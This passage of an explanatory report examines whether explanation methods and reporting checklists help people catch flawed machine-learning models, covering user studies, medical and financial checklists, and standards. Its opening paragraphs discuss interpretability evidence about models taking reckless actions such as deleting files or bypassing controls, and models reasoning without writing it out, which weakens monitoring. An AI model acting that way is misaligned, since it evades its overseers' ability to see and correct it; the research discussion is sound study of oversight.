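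Neither finding can be checked against a known right answer. Karvonen and colleagues note that the system cards for Mythos 5 and the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly hedge such findings for this reason. Their own results also call for caution, because the tools detected that two things were present without showing that one caused the other. Internal activity associated with wrongdoing could mean that the model recognised its action as wrong, or it could appear whenever a text mentions deleted files or bypassed controls, whatever the model does next.

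Lee and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in a translation model. Suppose all the doctors in the examples are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron that is active for these examples, and that makes the model choose a masculine word, could represent "doctor" or "male". If it represents "doctor", the model is choosing a gender from a profession, which may be a harmful bias, but there may be nothing wrong if it represents "male". Only examples that separate the two, such as a sentence about a male teacher or a female doctor, can show which it represents. A similar check for the finding about reckless actions would use conversations in which the model handles the same files and commands with full permission. If the "transgressive" activity appeared there too, it would be poor evidence that the model knew it was doing something wrong.

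Demand for such evidence is growing because models' written reasoning reveals less than it used to. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team at Anthropic now prioritises tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour and detecting unwritten reasoning. Barez and colleagues consider it unclear whether current methods for reading a model's internals are good enough for the serious failures that behavioural tests miss.

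## Studies of people using explanations to judge models

A heatmap can correctly mark the hospital tag on a knee X-ray, but an engineer may overlook the mark or think of a harmless reason for it, and release the flawed model anyway. Several research groups have therefore given people explanations and recorded their decisions. The results depend a good deal on the task and on whether participants were told what to look for.

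### Deciding whether to recommend a model

Alongside their 2020 experiment with birds and dogs, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for an imaginary company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw pictures of dogs, four breeds at a time, with each model's predictions and heatmaps. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model to customers, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason. These were the median ratings:

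| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Trained with spurious backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The testers firmly rejected the model trained on wrong labels, but mostly because they could see that it named the wrong breeds. For the same reason, they also rejected a model with a reset top layer and a model applied to breeds it had never learned. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that testers might depend less on predictions in a subject they know nothing about. Most people, for example, couldn't tell from an X-ray that a diagnosis of arthritis was wrong.

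Testers gave the model with spurious backgrounds a more mixed response. Most said the heatmap did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but their ratings varied widely, and some still recommended the model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps that reveal a shortcut may not lead to reliable decisions. However, the median rating fell by two points with two of the three methods. The study had no group that saw only predictions, so it is hard to say how much of that fall the heatmaps caused.

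The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues included such a group. The researchers warned a randomly chosen subset of the 200 participants about possible spurious signals. About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model before. Participants again rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 to 5, using SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores for named concepts, influential training images, or predictions alone.

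| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

People who saw only predictions gave the spurious model a 4, with or without the warning, so the predictions alone did not reveal the fault. Only TCAV users who had been warned rejected the model. Without a warning, a TCAV user may never think to test the right concept.

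The medians favor explanations slightly more than this conclusion suggests. Without a warning, users of SmoothGrad and TCAV also rated the spurious model one point below the normal one. Warned TCAV users showed the same gap, but rated both models a point lower. The warning also made people more suspicious of the normal model when they used TCAV or saw only predictions. A median of whole-number ratings is a coarse measure, since a few changed ratings can move it by a full point.

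### Learning to predict a biased model

Heatmaps did better when researchers tested understanding instead of asking for a recommendation. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant studied five images with the model's answers and, in most groups, a heatmap for each. They then had to predict the model's answers for seven new images without heatmaps. They did this three times. The researchers measured the usefulness of an explanation as

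utility = accuracy of people trained with explanations / accuracy of people trained without them

One task used a classifier of huskies and wolves that relied on the background, such as snow or grass. The model misclassified half of the images shown, so participants who just named the animal would predict the model's answer correctly only half the time. In a second task, a model sorted leaves from two plant families that are hard to tell apart by shape. In a third, a ResNet-50 often confused red foxes with kit foxes. The table gives the percentage of participants' predictions that were correct in the last round.

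| Heatmap during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Map of what stands out, made without the model | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Gradient | 73.3 | 82.4 | 58.2 |
| Gradient times input | 67.9 | 79.5 | 62.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 73.2 | 85.3 | 58.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |
| Occlusion | 78.1 | 82.9 | 55.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |

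For huskies and wolves, Grad-CAM's utility in the last round was 84.1/62.9, or 1.34. Over all three rounds, people did better with Grad-CAM, occlusion or SmoothGrad than with no heatmap, and each difference was larger than chance would explain. The map made without the model did not help, so the benefit did not come merely from looking at the pictures more carefully. This is good evidence that people can learn about a bias from heatmaps. It also weakens the objection that heatmaps only highlight whatever stands out, because people learned nothing about this classifier from a map that did only that.

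Colin and colleagues suggest that no heatmap helped with the foxes because a heatmap shows which parts of an image affect a model's output but not what the model detects there. Learning that the ears matter is of little use if both kinds of fox have ears and the model responds to some detail of their shape. They found support for this explanation: heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. By this measure, a hospital tag would be an easy case, since nothing in an untagged X-ray resembles it, while a difference in sharpness between two scanners would be much harder. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a thesis that includes this study, also concludes that heatmaps are sufficient for finding biases in simple settings but ineffective in complex ones.

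The husky task was also easier than an audit before release. The model misclassified half the images participants saw, and a husky on snow labelled "wolf" is a strong clue. The arthritis model that uses only the hospital tag gets 5% of its test images wrong. An engineer who looked at 15 of them, as many as each participant studied, would usually see one mistake or none. Predicting a model's answers also differs from recognising a fault. Colin and colleagues cite an experiment with artificial images in which people had to identify the features that biased a model. Neither concept-based nor counterfactual explanations made them more accurate than no explanation.

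Engineers can't easily use the usual automatic scores to choose an explanation method that will help people. Colin and colleagues also scored the heatmaps with a common test that deletes the highlighted pixels. On the two tasks where heatmaps helped, some of the methods that scored best on this test were the least useful to people.

### Marking concepts that should not matter

In 2025, Enouen and Galhotra held debugging sessions with six unpaid volunteers, all computer science graduate students. The students worked with two concept bottleneck models, one that showed its concepts as image patches and one that showed them as text. They used both models on two tasks: telling waterbirds from landbirds, where the background was misleading, and telling cats from dogs, where the misleading cue was whether the scene was indoors. The instructions explained shortcut learning, using wolves on snow as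 the example, and asked the students to mark any concepts that seemed spurious.

Two students examined each trained copy of a model. Their agreement about image patches was 97.9% for birds and 82.4% for cats and dogs, but only 51.4% and 44.8% for text. The patch figures may overstate how closely the students' judgments matched. If agreement includes concepts that neither student marked, two people who each picked 10 concepts at random from 100 would agree on about 82% of them.

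Enouen and Galhotra then tested whether the marks led to better models. The table gives each model's accuracy on its worst group, such as waterbirds photographed on land.

| | Birds, patches | Birds, text | Cats and dogs, patches | Cats and dogs, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9% | 25.8% | 52.4% | 84.5% |
| Marked concepts deleted | 74.4% | 13.9% | 55.0% | 73.9% |
| Deleted, then retrained with their method | 79.4% | 51.9% | 57.3% | 89.3% |

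The students' marks were therefore useful, but dependable only with a repair method. Deleting the marked text concepts made the models worse, because they had few other concepts to use. When the researchers had a language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, mark the text concepts instead, the retrained models reached 58.3% on birds and 87.5% on cats and dogs, which is about as good as the students' result given the large variation between runs. "Beach" is an easy concept to reject in a bird classifier, even for someone who knows little about birds. The students had also been told what kind of fault to expect, like the warned group in the 2022 study, and the researchers had added some possibly spurious text concepts for them to find.

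### How practitioners look for faults

Working engineers don't always start by suspecting that a model uses the wrong cue. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023), in *Faulty or Ready?*, interviewed 18 practitioners with at least three years' experience in companies or public organisations. They asked each one to imagine taking over an image classifier that tells blind people what kind of room they are in. An intern had trained it on pictures from the web, and the practitioner had to decide whether it was ready for use. The brief included an accuracy score, a table of which rooms the model confused, and some example images.

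The researchers had put several warning signs in the brief. The training pictures were bright and professional, while blind users would take ordinary photographs at home. A television appeared in every training picture of a living room and in no other training picture. Yet most practitioners concentrated on visible errors, usually the kinds of room that the model confused most often. Only two mentioned natural changes in the images, such as poor light. Six worried about wrong answers given with high confidence, which are hard to catch once a model is in use. Three-quarters of the more experienced practitioners discussed searching for hidden faults only after the interviewer prompted them.

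Some checked whether the model had learned sensible features by looking for a fridge or an oven in the heatmap of a kitchen. Others did not know, or did not remember, that a model can give right answers for the wrong reasons. A few knew this but didn't consider it a fault if the answers were right. One said that once a model reached 99.9% accuracy, "I don't look at the saliency maps anymore." They would test the model on new images that resembled those in use, and investigate its features only if it made more errors on them. This is reasonable when such images exist, and it would expose the hospital tag. But Balayn and colleagues note that contracts and privacy rules can prevent a team from collecting them.

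Practitioners rarely used debugging tools from research, and most did not know the literature on them. They also had no precise rule for when a model was good enough to release, so it is unclear what result from an explanation would have changed their decision.

A related study suggests that better access to explanations would help some practitioners. For *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) built an interface that combined heatmaps, text descriptions of the features a model used, error tables and a search function. They gave 18 practitioners an hour to examine a classifier of ten bird species with several planted faults. For example, cacti appeared in every training picture of a Gila woodpecker and in no others. The model also identified monk parakeets only by their green colour, and pine grosbeaks by the red of the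 males, although the females are yellow.

Two-thirds of the practitioners identified faults. On average they found 3.5 faults with suitable repairs, counting a well-described fault without a repair as half. Experienced people found up to seven. Some beginners found one or none because they did not know where to start, and three experienced practitioners found fewer than two because they did not want to examine the model's features. Participants sometimes misread explanations as confirming what they already believed, which led them to the wrong fault.

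As in the interviews, practitioners did not consider that a model could be right for the wrong reasons until the researchers prompted them. A correct "Gila woodpecker" prediction that depends on the cactus is one such fault. The average of 3.5 includes some help, because the researchers brought up four particular failures after each practitioner had explored freely. The study had no comparison group without explanations, so it shows how people can use explanations but not how many more faults they find with them. The 2022 paper also drew on 18 preliminary interviews about a room classifier, which may well be the interviews published in 2023. If so, the two papers are not independent evidence about practice.

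### When a convincing explanation gets in the way

An explanation can also lead people to trust a wrong answer or a faulty model. In their review of such problems, *Why do explanations fail?*, Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) warn that users may accept an explanation without noticing that it misdescribes the model, and that practitioners often neglect to check for this. When two explanation methods disagree, some people choose the more popular one.

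Explanations from language models carry a particular risk because they are fluent whether or not the answer is right. In May 2026, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using questions from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. They hired high-school graduates, who could follow the explanations but rarely solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. The participants were split into groups of 25. One group saw only the answers, and each of the others also saw one type of explanation: the model's full written reasoning, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it.

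The last two columns of the table are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted, explanation rated helpful | Wrong answers accepted, explanation rated unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | – | – |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 84% | 22% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 71% | 18% |
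| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 60% | 50% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 45% | 50% |

Palod and colleagues describe reasoning and one-sided arguments as persuasive but not informative. The first two columns only partly support this. People who saw the full reasoning accepted many more right answers than people who saw no explanation, and about the same share of wrong ones, so the reasoning helped them somewhat. The argument for the answer fits the description a little better because it raised acceptance of wrong answers too, though far less than of right ones.

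The last two columns show the danger more clearly. When people found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 84% of the wrong answers, compared with 22% when they found it unhelpful. The pattern was similar for summaries. A tester who reads a plausible chain of reasoning may therefore stop looking for the mistake. But this comparison can't prove that the reasoning persuaded people, because someone who has already decided that an answer is right may then call the explanation helpful. The explanations that people found unhelpful also accompanied wrong answers more often.

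People who saw arguments for and against an answer accepted wrong answers least often, 46.9% of the time, compared with 54.2% for people who saw the answer alone. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a difference between two groups has a standard error of about seven percentage points, and the advantage could easily be due to chance. The format would still be worth testing on a larger scale, since a developer could adopt it with little effort.

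Palod and colleagues review earlier experiments that also found overtrust. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people agree more with an AI system's recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were right. Sunnie Kim and colleagues found the same pattern with language models, but people relied less on wrong answers when the system showed sources or its explanation contained inconsistencies. A contradiction in a model's explanation may therefore be more useful to an auditor than a coherent one.

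### Small groups, hired participants and artificial tasks

Two of the 18 practitioners interviewed raised the problem of natural changes in images. If the 18 had been a random sample, the true share among all practitioners could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 33%, but Balayn and colleagues found them through their own contacts, social networks and referrals. The interviews show that experienced people overlook certain faults, but give only a rough idea of how many do. Practice may also have changed since the interviews.

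A participant paid $1.40 for a few minutes' work has less knowledge, less time and less at stake than a hospital engineer deciding whether to release a model. The experiments could therefore understate how useful explanations are, since experienced practitioners found more faults than beginners in the 2022 study. Experience can also hinder people, as it did the three who refused to look at features. None of these experiments had radiologists judge an X-ray model, although a radiologist is the person most likely to know that a highlighted area is irrelevant.

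People's expectations can also distort the results. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (2021) points out that a model is easier to predict when it behaves as people expect. A person can correctly guess that a dog classifier will output "dog" without an explanation, and researchers may then credit the explanation for the guess. For huskies and foxes, Colin's group avoided this by making half of the model's answers wrong, but they did not control for participants' prior knowledge of leaves.

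Artificial tasks also include a much higher share of faulty models than real work does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tester using heatmaps rejects 80% of faulty models and 30% of sound ones. If half the models are faulty, as in a typical experiment, 73% of the rejected models are faulty. If only 5 in 100 are faulty, the tester rejects 4 of those and about 28 of the 95 sound ones, so only about 12% of the rejections are correct. A team that has to investigate about seven false alarms for every real fault may soon stop paying attention to the heatmaps.

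## Checklists for builders and reviewers

Three-quarters of the more experienced practitioners in Balayn's interviews discussed hidden faults only after the interviewer brought them up. A checklist can provide that prompt on every project. Explanation methods also don't specify who must look for which fault, at what stage, and what they must write down, but a checklist can. For example, it can require a radiologist to examine heatmaps of knee X-rays before the hospital installs the model.

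### REFORMS, for science that uses machine learning

*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is a checklist for research that uses a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. Nineteen researchers from several fields agreed on its 32 items. Its eight modules follow the course of a study: goals, reproducibility, data quality, preprocessing, modelling, leakage, metrics, and limits. Authors using the checklist note where their paper addresses each item so that a referee can check.

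The leakage module defines leakage as "a spurious relationship between the features and the target variable" that arises from how researchers gathered, processed or modelled the data. That is broad enough to cover the hospital tag. The module has three items:

- Item 6a: preprocessing and modelling must use only the training data. Kapoor and colleagues cite 21 papers on premature birth whose authors had oversampled their data before splitting it, which made the test set artificially similar to the training set.
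- Item 6b: authors must deal with duplicates and related cases, such as two X-rays of one patient that fall on either side of the split.
- Item 6c: authors must justify that each input "is legitimate for the task at hand".

Epic, an American health software company, sold hospitals a model for predicting sepsis that used antibiotic prescriptions as an input, even though doctors usually prescribe antibiotics after diagnosing sepsis. An honest answer to item 6c would have exposed both this problem and the discharge codes in Ramadan's study without any explanation method.

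Other items cover faults that explanations rarely reveal. Authors define the outcome under item 3d and note where it differs from what they want to measure, which addresses the proxy label problem. They explain under item 3g why their data represent the population they make claims about. Item 8a covers evidence that the results hold elsewhere, and its guidance mentions shortcut learning by name. Item 8b covers the settings where authors expect the results to fail.

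None of the 32 items in REFORMS concerns explanations. Explanations come up only in the guidance on choosing a type of model, which notes that a clinical model may need to be interpretable. Michael Lones, who helped to write REFORMS, goes further in *Why Doesn't My Model Work?* (The Gradient, 2024), advising developers to look at a saliency map and to expect poor results on new data if the model focuses on the background. Clark's watermark experiment is a reason to be cautious about adding that advice to the checklist, because heatmaps highlighted the watermark whether or not the network had learned to rely on it.

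*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) introduced "model info sheets", a forerunner of the leakage items. Researchers who fill one in must argue in writing that their study is free of each type of leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan proposed the sheets because existing checklists did not cover leakage, which they had found to affect hundreds of papers in 17 fields.

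### A Dutch checklist for explainable AI

Hogeschool Utrecht's *Checklist Explainable AI* is for banks, lenders and other financial firms. Its makers describe it in a white paper, *A Checklist for Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (van den Berg, van der Haas and colleagues, 2022). They drew on published research, 15 interviews about four uses of AI at a bank and a business lender, and two focus groups. The result has 18 checkpoints containing 49 questions. Each checkpoint has a stage, a person responsible for the decision and a person accountable for approving it. These are some of them:

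| Checkpoint | Stage | Responsible | Accountable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks of the AI system | Business and data understanding | Business analyst | Product owner |
| Data of the AI system | Model development | Model developer | Model owner |
| Explanation method, technique and tool | Model development | Model developer | Model owner |
| Evaluation of the explanations | Model operations | Model validator | Product owner |

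The earlier questions cover who needs an explanation and why. In the next three, the developer chooses a general approach, such as explaining single predictions after training or building a readable model, then a technique, such as SHAP or LIME, and then the software. Other questions cover the explanation's style, level of detail and timing.

This checklist assigns roles more exactly than the others, but the person who builds the model also answers most of the questions about it. The validator has only one checkpoint, in the operations stage, which covers whether the explanations work for their users. One suggested measure is user satisfaction, which is a poor guide to accuracy if people behave as they did in Palod's experiment.

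Floryn, the lender in the study, uses a model to predict whether its underwriters will accept a loan application, and SHAP to show sales staff which features counted for or against the applicant. The underwriters' decision is the right label if the aim is to speed up their work, but it is a proxy if the aim is to lend to firms that will repay. In that case, SHAP would faithfully explain a prediction of the wrong outcome. A team might notice this when it answers the question "What is the purpose of AI in the use case?", but not from any of the questions about explanations.

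### Three medical checklists

The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) replaced a 2015 checklist for studies of models that predict a diagnosis or a patient's future health. It has 27 items, some with several parts, but none on explanations. It is strong on design mismatches because researchers must define every predictor, "including how and when they were measured", and describe the treatments patients received and how the analysis handled them. The pneumonia team would have had to report that asthma patients went straight to intensive care, or admit that they did not know.

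*Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024) updates a 2020 checklist with the help of a panel of 72 people. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to each of 44 items and should give a reason for any "no" or "not applicable". Item 31, on explanations, begins "If applied", so only authors who used an explanation method need to describe it and how they validated it. Other items cover cropping, robustness, tests on data from another institution, and an analysis of the cases the model got wrong.

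The third checklist, CLIX-M, covers only explanations. Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025) present its 14 items in *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*. They wrote it because they found that the other medical checklists covered explanations in too little detail. Clinicians rate each explanation on four-point scales for relevance, coherence with medical reasoning, and usefulness for action. Data scientists measure other qualities, such as whether explanations stay the same when the model is retrained. Item 12, on troubleshooting, involves comparing the main contributors to right predictions with the main contributors to wrong ones.

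In CLIX-M, Brankovic and colleagues advise showing users only variables that are highly relevant and that they can act on, but this could hide a fault. A doctor would see the joint space and the patient's weight, but not the hospital code that the model also uses. The developers would still have the full list, so the advice is safe only if someone with medical knowledge has examined that list first.

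### What the items require of an explanation

Some items require builders to provide, describe or rate an explanation, and others require them to use one to test for a particular fault. The table counts both kinds and gives examples of items that look for faults by other means. The Dutch figures count questions. The count of tests for CLIX-M is generous because it includes both the item on bias and the troubleshooting item, which isn't about a specific fault.

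| Checklist | Provide, describe or rate an explanation | Use an explanation to test for a fault | Look for faults without an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| REFORMS | 0 of 32 | 0 | Leakage, outside data |
| Dutch financial checklist | 38 of 49 | 0 | Data quality, risks |
| TRIPOD+AI | 0 of 27 | 0 | Differences between hospitals |
| CLAIM | 1 of 44 | 0 | Outside data, analysis of errors |
| CLIX-M | 12 of 14 | 2 | None |

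Items about providing or rating an explanation outnumber tests by 51 to 2. The checklists with the best tests for faults hardly mention explanations, and the ones devoted to explanations contain few tests. This makes some sense, since customers and doctors want explanations for reasons other than debugging. But a team that completes the Dutch checklist could choose a method, explain its choice and give clear explanations to everyone who needs them without ever using them to check whether the model relies on a shortcut.

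### Running the hospital tag through each checklist

Suppose the engineer has a test set of 1,000 knee X-rays in the same proportions as before, and a model that uses only the tag. One hospital prints the tag on all its images, and the others never do.

| | Tagging hospital | Other hospitals | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arthritic knees | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Healthy knees | 25 | 475 | 500 |
| Model's answer | Always "arthritis" | Always "healthy" | |
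| Accuracy | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 |

Item 12d of TRIPOD+AI covers differences in performance between hospitals. If the engineer compares accuracy, she will find a reassuring 95% at every hospital. Comparing predicted risks with actual rates would not help either, because a model that gave tagged knees a 95% risk and untagged knees a 5% risk would be exactly right on average at every hospital. The fault appears only when she computes the AUROC within each hospital, because the model can't distinguish between patients at the same hospital. Collins and colleagues leave the choice of measure to her, and the matching results item begins "If examined", so she could also report that she did not look.

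CLAIM's item 39, on failure analysis, offers an easier way to find the problem. The model makes 50 errors. All 25 healthy knees that it calls arthritic have the tag, and none of the 25 arthritic knees that it misses do. Only 5% of healthy knees have the tag, so if it were unrelated to the errors, the chance that three of those false positives would all have it would be about 1 in 8,000. Anyone who opened a few of these images and noticed the lettering would have strong reason to suspect it. But the item requires only information that helps readers understand the errors, and Tejani and colleagues merely suggest that authors consider showing examples. A table counting each type of error would probably satisfy it.

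With CLIX-M, the engineer would have clinicians rate her heatmaps. A radiologist who saw a bright patch over the corner of the image should rate it "very irrelevant". An explanation would lead to the tag only through this rating, and only if the sample includes tagged X-rays, the heatmap marks the tag, and someone follows up the low rating. Brankovic and colleagues set no general pass mark for the ratings. The troubleshooting item adds little here because the model's right and wrong "arthritis" answers both come from the tag, so their heatmaps would look alike.

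A low rating could also be a false alarm caused by lettering that merely stands out or by a harmless suppressor. To check, the engineer would need to erase the tag and rerun the model.

The next table gives the closest item in each checklist, the work that would uncover the tag, and an answer that would satisfy the item without that work.

| Checklist | Closest item | Work that would reveal the tag | Answer that passes without it |
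|---|---|---|---|
| REFORMS | 8a, evidence from elsewhere | Test at a clinic that prints no tag | Argue that other clinics are similar |
| Dutch financial checklist | Quality of the data | Compare images from each hospital | Report missing values and label errors |
| TRIPOD+AI | 12d, differences between hospitals | Compute AUROC within each hospital | Report equal accuracy |
| CLAIM | 39, failure analysis | Look at the wrongly classified images | Give a table of error counts |
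| CLIX-M | 2, domain relevance | Have a radiologist rate heatmaps of tagged images, then erase the tag | Report the ratings and stop |

None of the five checklists would require the engineer to find the tag. Item 6c of REFORMS comes close because REFORMS defines leakage broadly, but she can reply that the input is an X-ray, which doctors have when they make the diagnosis. She would not have to justify the tag separately, because it is part of the image. If the data were a table of patient records with a "hospital" column, the same item would require her to justify that column.

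### Evidence on whether checklists change anything

Kapoor and colleagues report the clearest change at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. About half of the papers submitted in 2018 included the code and data needed to reproduce their results. In 2019 the organisers introduced a checklist that recommended including them, and the share rose to over 75%. Other changes may have contributed, but the rise is large, and shared code has helped outsiders find errors in published work.

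Evidence about CLAIM is plentiful but less encouraging. *Adherence to the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Koçak et al., 2025) combined earlier reviews that had checked papers against the 2020 version. In 421 studies, the median paper reported 68% of the applicable items. The item on explanation methods and their validation and the item on failure analysis were each missing from at least half of the papers. Those two items are among the most likely to lead someone to the tag.

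Papers published after CLAIM reported more of the applicable items than earlier ones, but Koçak and colleagues found no upward trend in the years since. Gradual improvement in the field, or a change in the kinds of paper that reviewers picked, could also explain the difference. However, *AI in radiological imaging of soft-tissue and bone tumours*, a review of 325 studies, found that scores rose by year.

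A high score can also hide the most important gap. *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis*, a review of dental imaging, found average compliance of 73.3%, although none of the studies had tested its model on outside data and only one reported an explanation method. Every item counts equally, so a paper that skips the outside test loses one point in 40, the same as a paper that doesn't name its funders. In *A systematic review of artificial intelligence in radiotherapy associated cardiovascular toxicity*, 34 imaging studies averaged 71%, but only 11 had tested on outside data and only 6 described an explanation method.

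Studies with better methods also tend to be better reported. *Artificial intelligence for MRI stroke detection* used a similar checklist, MI-CLAIM, and found that studies at low risk of bias reported 84% of its items, compared with 63% for the others. But none of these studies reported following MI-CLAIM, so the checklist is unlikely to have caused the difference. Careful teams probably do better work and describe it better.

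All of these reviews measure what papers report, which is different from what teams find. A paper gets credit for a failure analysis even if the analysis uncovered no fault, and a team that found a fault and fixed it before publication may never mention it. The scores are also somewhat subjective. Of the 28 reviews in Koçak's analysis that used several readers, only three measured how well the readers agreed.

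In the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues, TCAV users rejected the faulty model only after a warning, which is more direct evidence that prompts matter. A checklist item that named the fault might have the same effect, but it might also make reviewers more suspicious of sound models, as the warning did.

### Box-ticking and the reply to it

Critics object that checklists reward people for completing the form. A busy team will look for the easiest acceptable answer, and the completed form may then give managers more confidence than the work deserves. *Exploring the potential of XAI methods in generating clinically meaningful explanations*, a study of glucose prediction in diabetes, illustrates the risk. Clinicians compared the model's decision paths with standard protocols, and the researchers checked its thresholds against published work. The paper concludes that the patterns reflect real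 mechanisms rather than coincidental correlations, "satisfying the CLIX-M requirement for clinical plausibility".

The conclusion goes too far, because a pattern can agree with a protocol and still reflect how a particular hospital treats or records its patients. Brankovic and colleagues warn that common explanation methods such as SHAP and LIME show correlations and do not establish causes. They also call CLIX-M provisional and plan a wider expert survey to refine it.

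Builders can also easily avoid an item by answering "not applicable". *Explanation and Elaboration with Examples for CLEAR (CLEAR-E3)*, a guide to a checklist for measurements that software extracts from medical images, recommends this answer mainly for items that contain the words "if applicable". Even under that rule, an engineer who made no heatmaps could answer "not applicable" to CLAIM's item on explanations.

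Van den Berg's group anticipated the objection and distinguished two kinds of checklist. With a "read-do" checklist, people read each item and then do it. With a "do-confirm" checklist, professionals do their work and then confirm that they have missed nothing. The group intends its checklist to be do-confirm, and advises teams to use the checkpoints as headings in the project's documentation so that each one needs a written decision. It also asks users to report how the checklist works in practice.

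Another reply is that critics expect the wrong thing of a reporting checklist. Collins and colleagues state that TRIPOD+AI is "not a quality appraisal tool" and refer readers to a separate tool, PROBAST, for judging a study's risk of bias. This is a fair point, but people use checklists in ways their makers did not intend. Tejani and colleagues note that some researchers treat CLAIM as a scoring system.

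The reply from van den Berg's group is more useful because it suggests a remedy. A reviewer can challenge a written argument or repeat a measurement more easily than dispute a tick, so the items in these checklists could be rewritten to require arguments or measurements. For the knee model, one item might read: before release, a person who did not build the model examines 20 wrong answers of each type, writes down anything the images share apart from the disease, removes it from 100 images and records how many answers change. With the tag-only model, erasing the tag from 100 X-rays would change all 100 answers.

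That item would take an afternoon and needs no explanation method, but it requires errors to examine, as the error-grouping tool Barlow does. If the tag matched the label perfectly, the reviewer would have to compare correctly classified images from the two classes or use a heatmap to find candidates to erase.

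## Standards and law on explanations before deployment

A developer can ignore a voluntary checklist without breaking any rule. International standards, regulators' guidance and laws are harder to ignore, and a company that sells the knee X-ray model in Europe and the United States would have to deal with all three.

### Advice, standards and law

ISO/IEC TS 6254 gives advice on explanations of AI systems. It is a technical specification, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish when a subject is still developing or experts are not ready to agree on a full standard. Following it is voluntary unless a contract or law refers to it.

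ISO/IEC 42001 is a certifiable standard for how an organisation manages its AI work, meaning that it contains requirements an outside auditor can check. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists it alongside ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that issue the certificates. The certificate covers the organisation's management, so a certified company could still sell a model that depends on the hospital tag.

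Europe also has harmonised standards, which experts write at the European Commission's request to turn a law into technical detail. If a company follows a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that it has met the matching legal requirements. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, public authorities then bear the burden of proving that the product does not comply.

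| Text | Example | Must a developer follow it? | Benefit of following it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical specification | ISO/IEC TS 6254 | No | Advice |
| Certifiable standard | ISO/IEC 42001 | No, but customers may insist | A certificate |
| Regulatory guidance | US Food and Drug Administration guidance on AI devices | No, but the regulator may question a different approach | A smoother review |
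| Harmonised standard | European standards for the AI Act | No | Presumed compliance |
| Law | EU AI Act | Yes | Legal access to the market |

### ISO/IEC TS 6254

ISO/IEC TS 6254, published in September 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025), covers methods for explaining machine learning models and AI systems, and gives guidance on which methods suit which purposes at each stage of a system's life. Its broad definition of explainability includes analysing a system's errors as well as explaining its outputs.

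The overview's stated objectives include finding faults. It says explanations can help people identify the causes of a wrong decision, make sure that a decision "was taken for the right reasons", and strengthen confidence in the system. The second example covers shortcuts, because a model that relies on the hospital tag usually gives the right answer for the wrong reason. Strengthening confidence could work against the other two aims, since people in Palod's experiment who found an explanation helpful accepted most of the wrong answers it accompanied.

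TS 6254 divides the people concerned into ten groups: users, developers, product or service providers, platform providers, system integrators, data providers, evaluators, auditors, people affected by the system, and authorities. ISO and IEC sell the full text, and the free preview ends partway through the objectives for users. The introduction and overview give these objectives:

| Person | Reason for wanting an explanation |
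|---|---|
| User, such as a doctor or judge | Check that decisions are appropriate and harmless; justify their own actions; learn about the subject |
| Developer | Find and fix bugs; improve the system; decide whether to deploy it |
| Service provider | Show that the system meets legal requirements |
| End user, such as a loan applicant | Understand the parts of a decision that they can influence |
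| Policy maker | Learn what the methods can and cannot do |

The specific objectives for evaluators and auditors are behind the paywall, but they must be short because, according to the contents page, the headings for eight roles, including evaluator, auditor and regulator, all fall on the same page.

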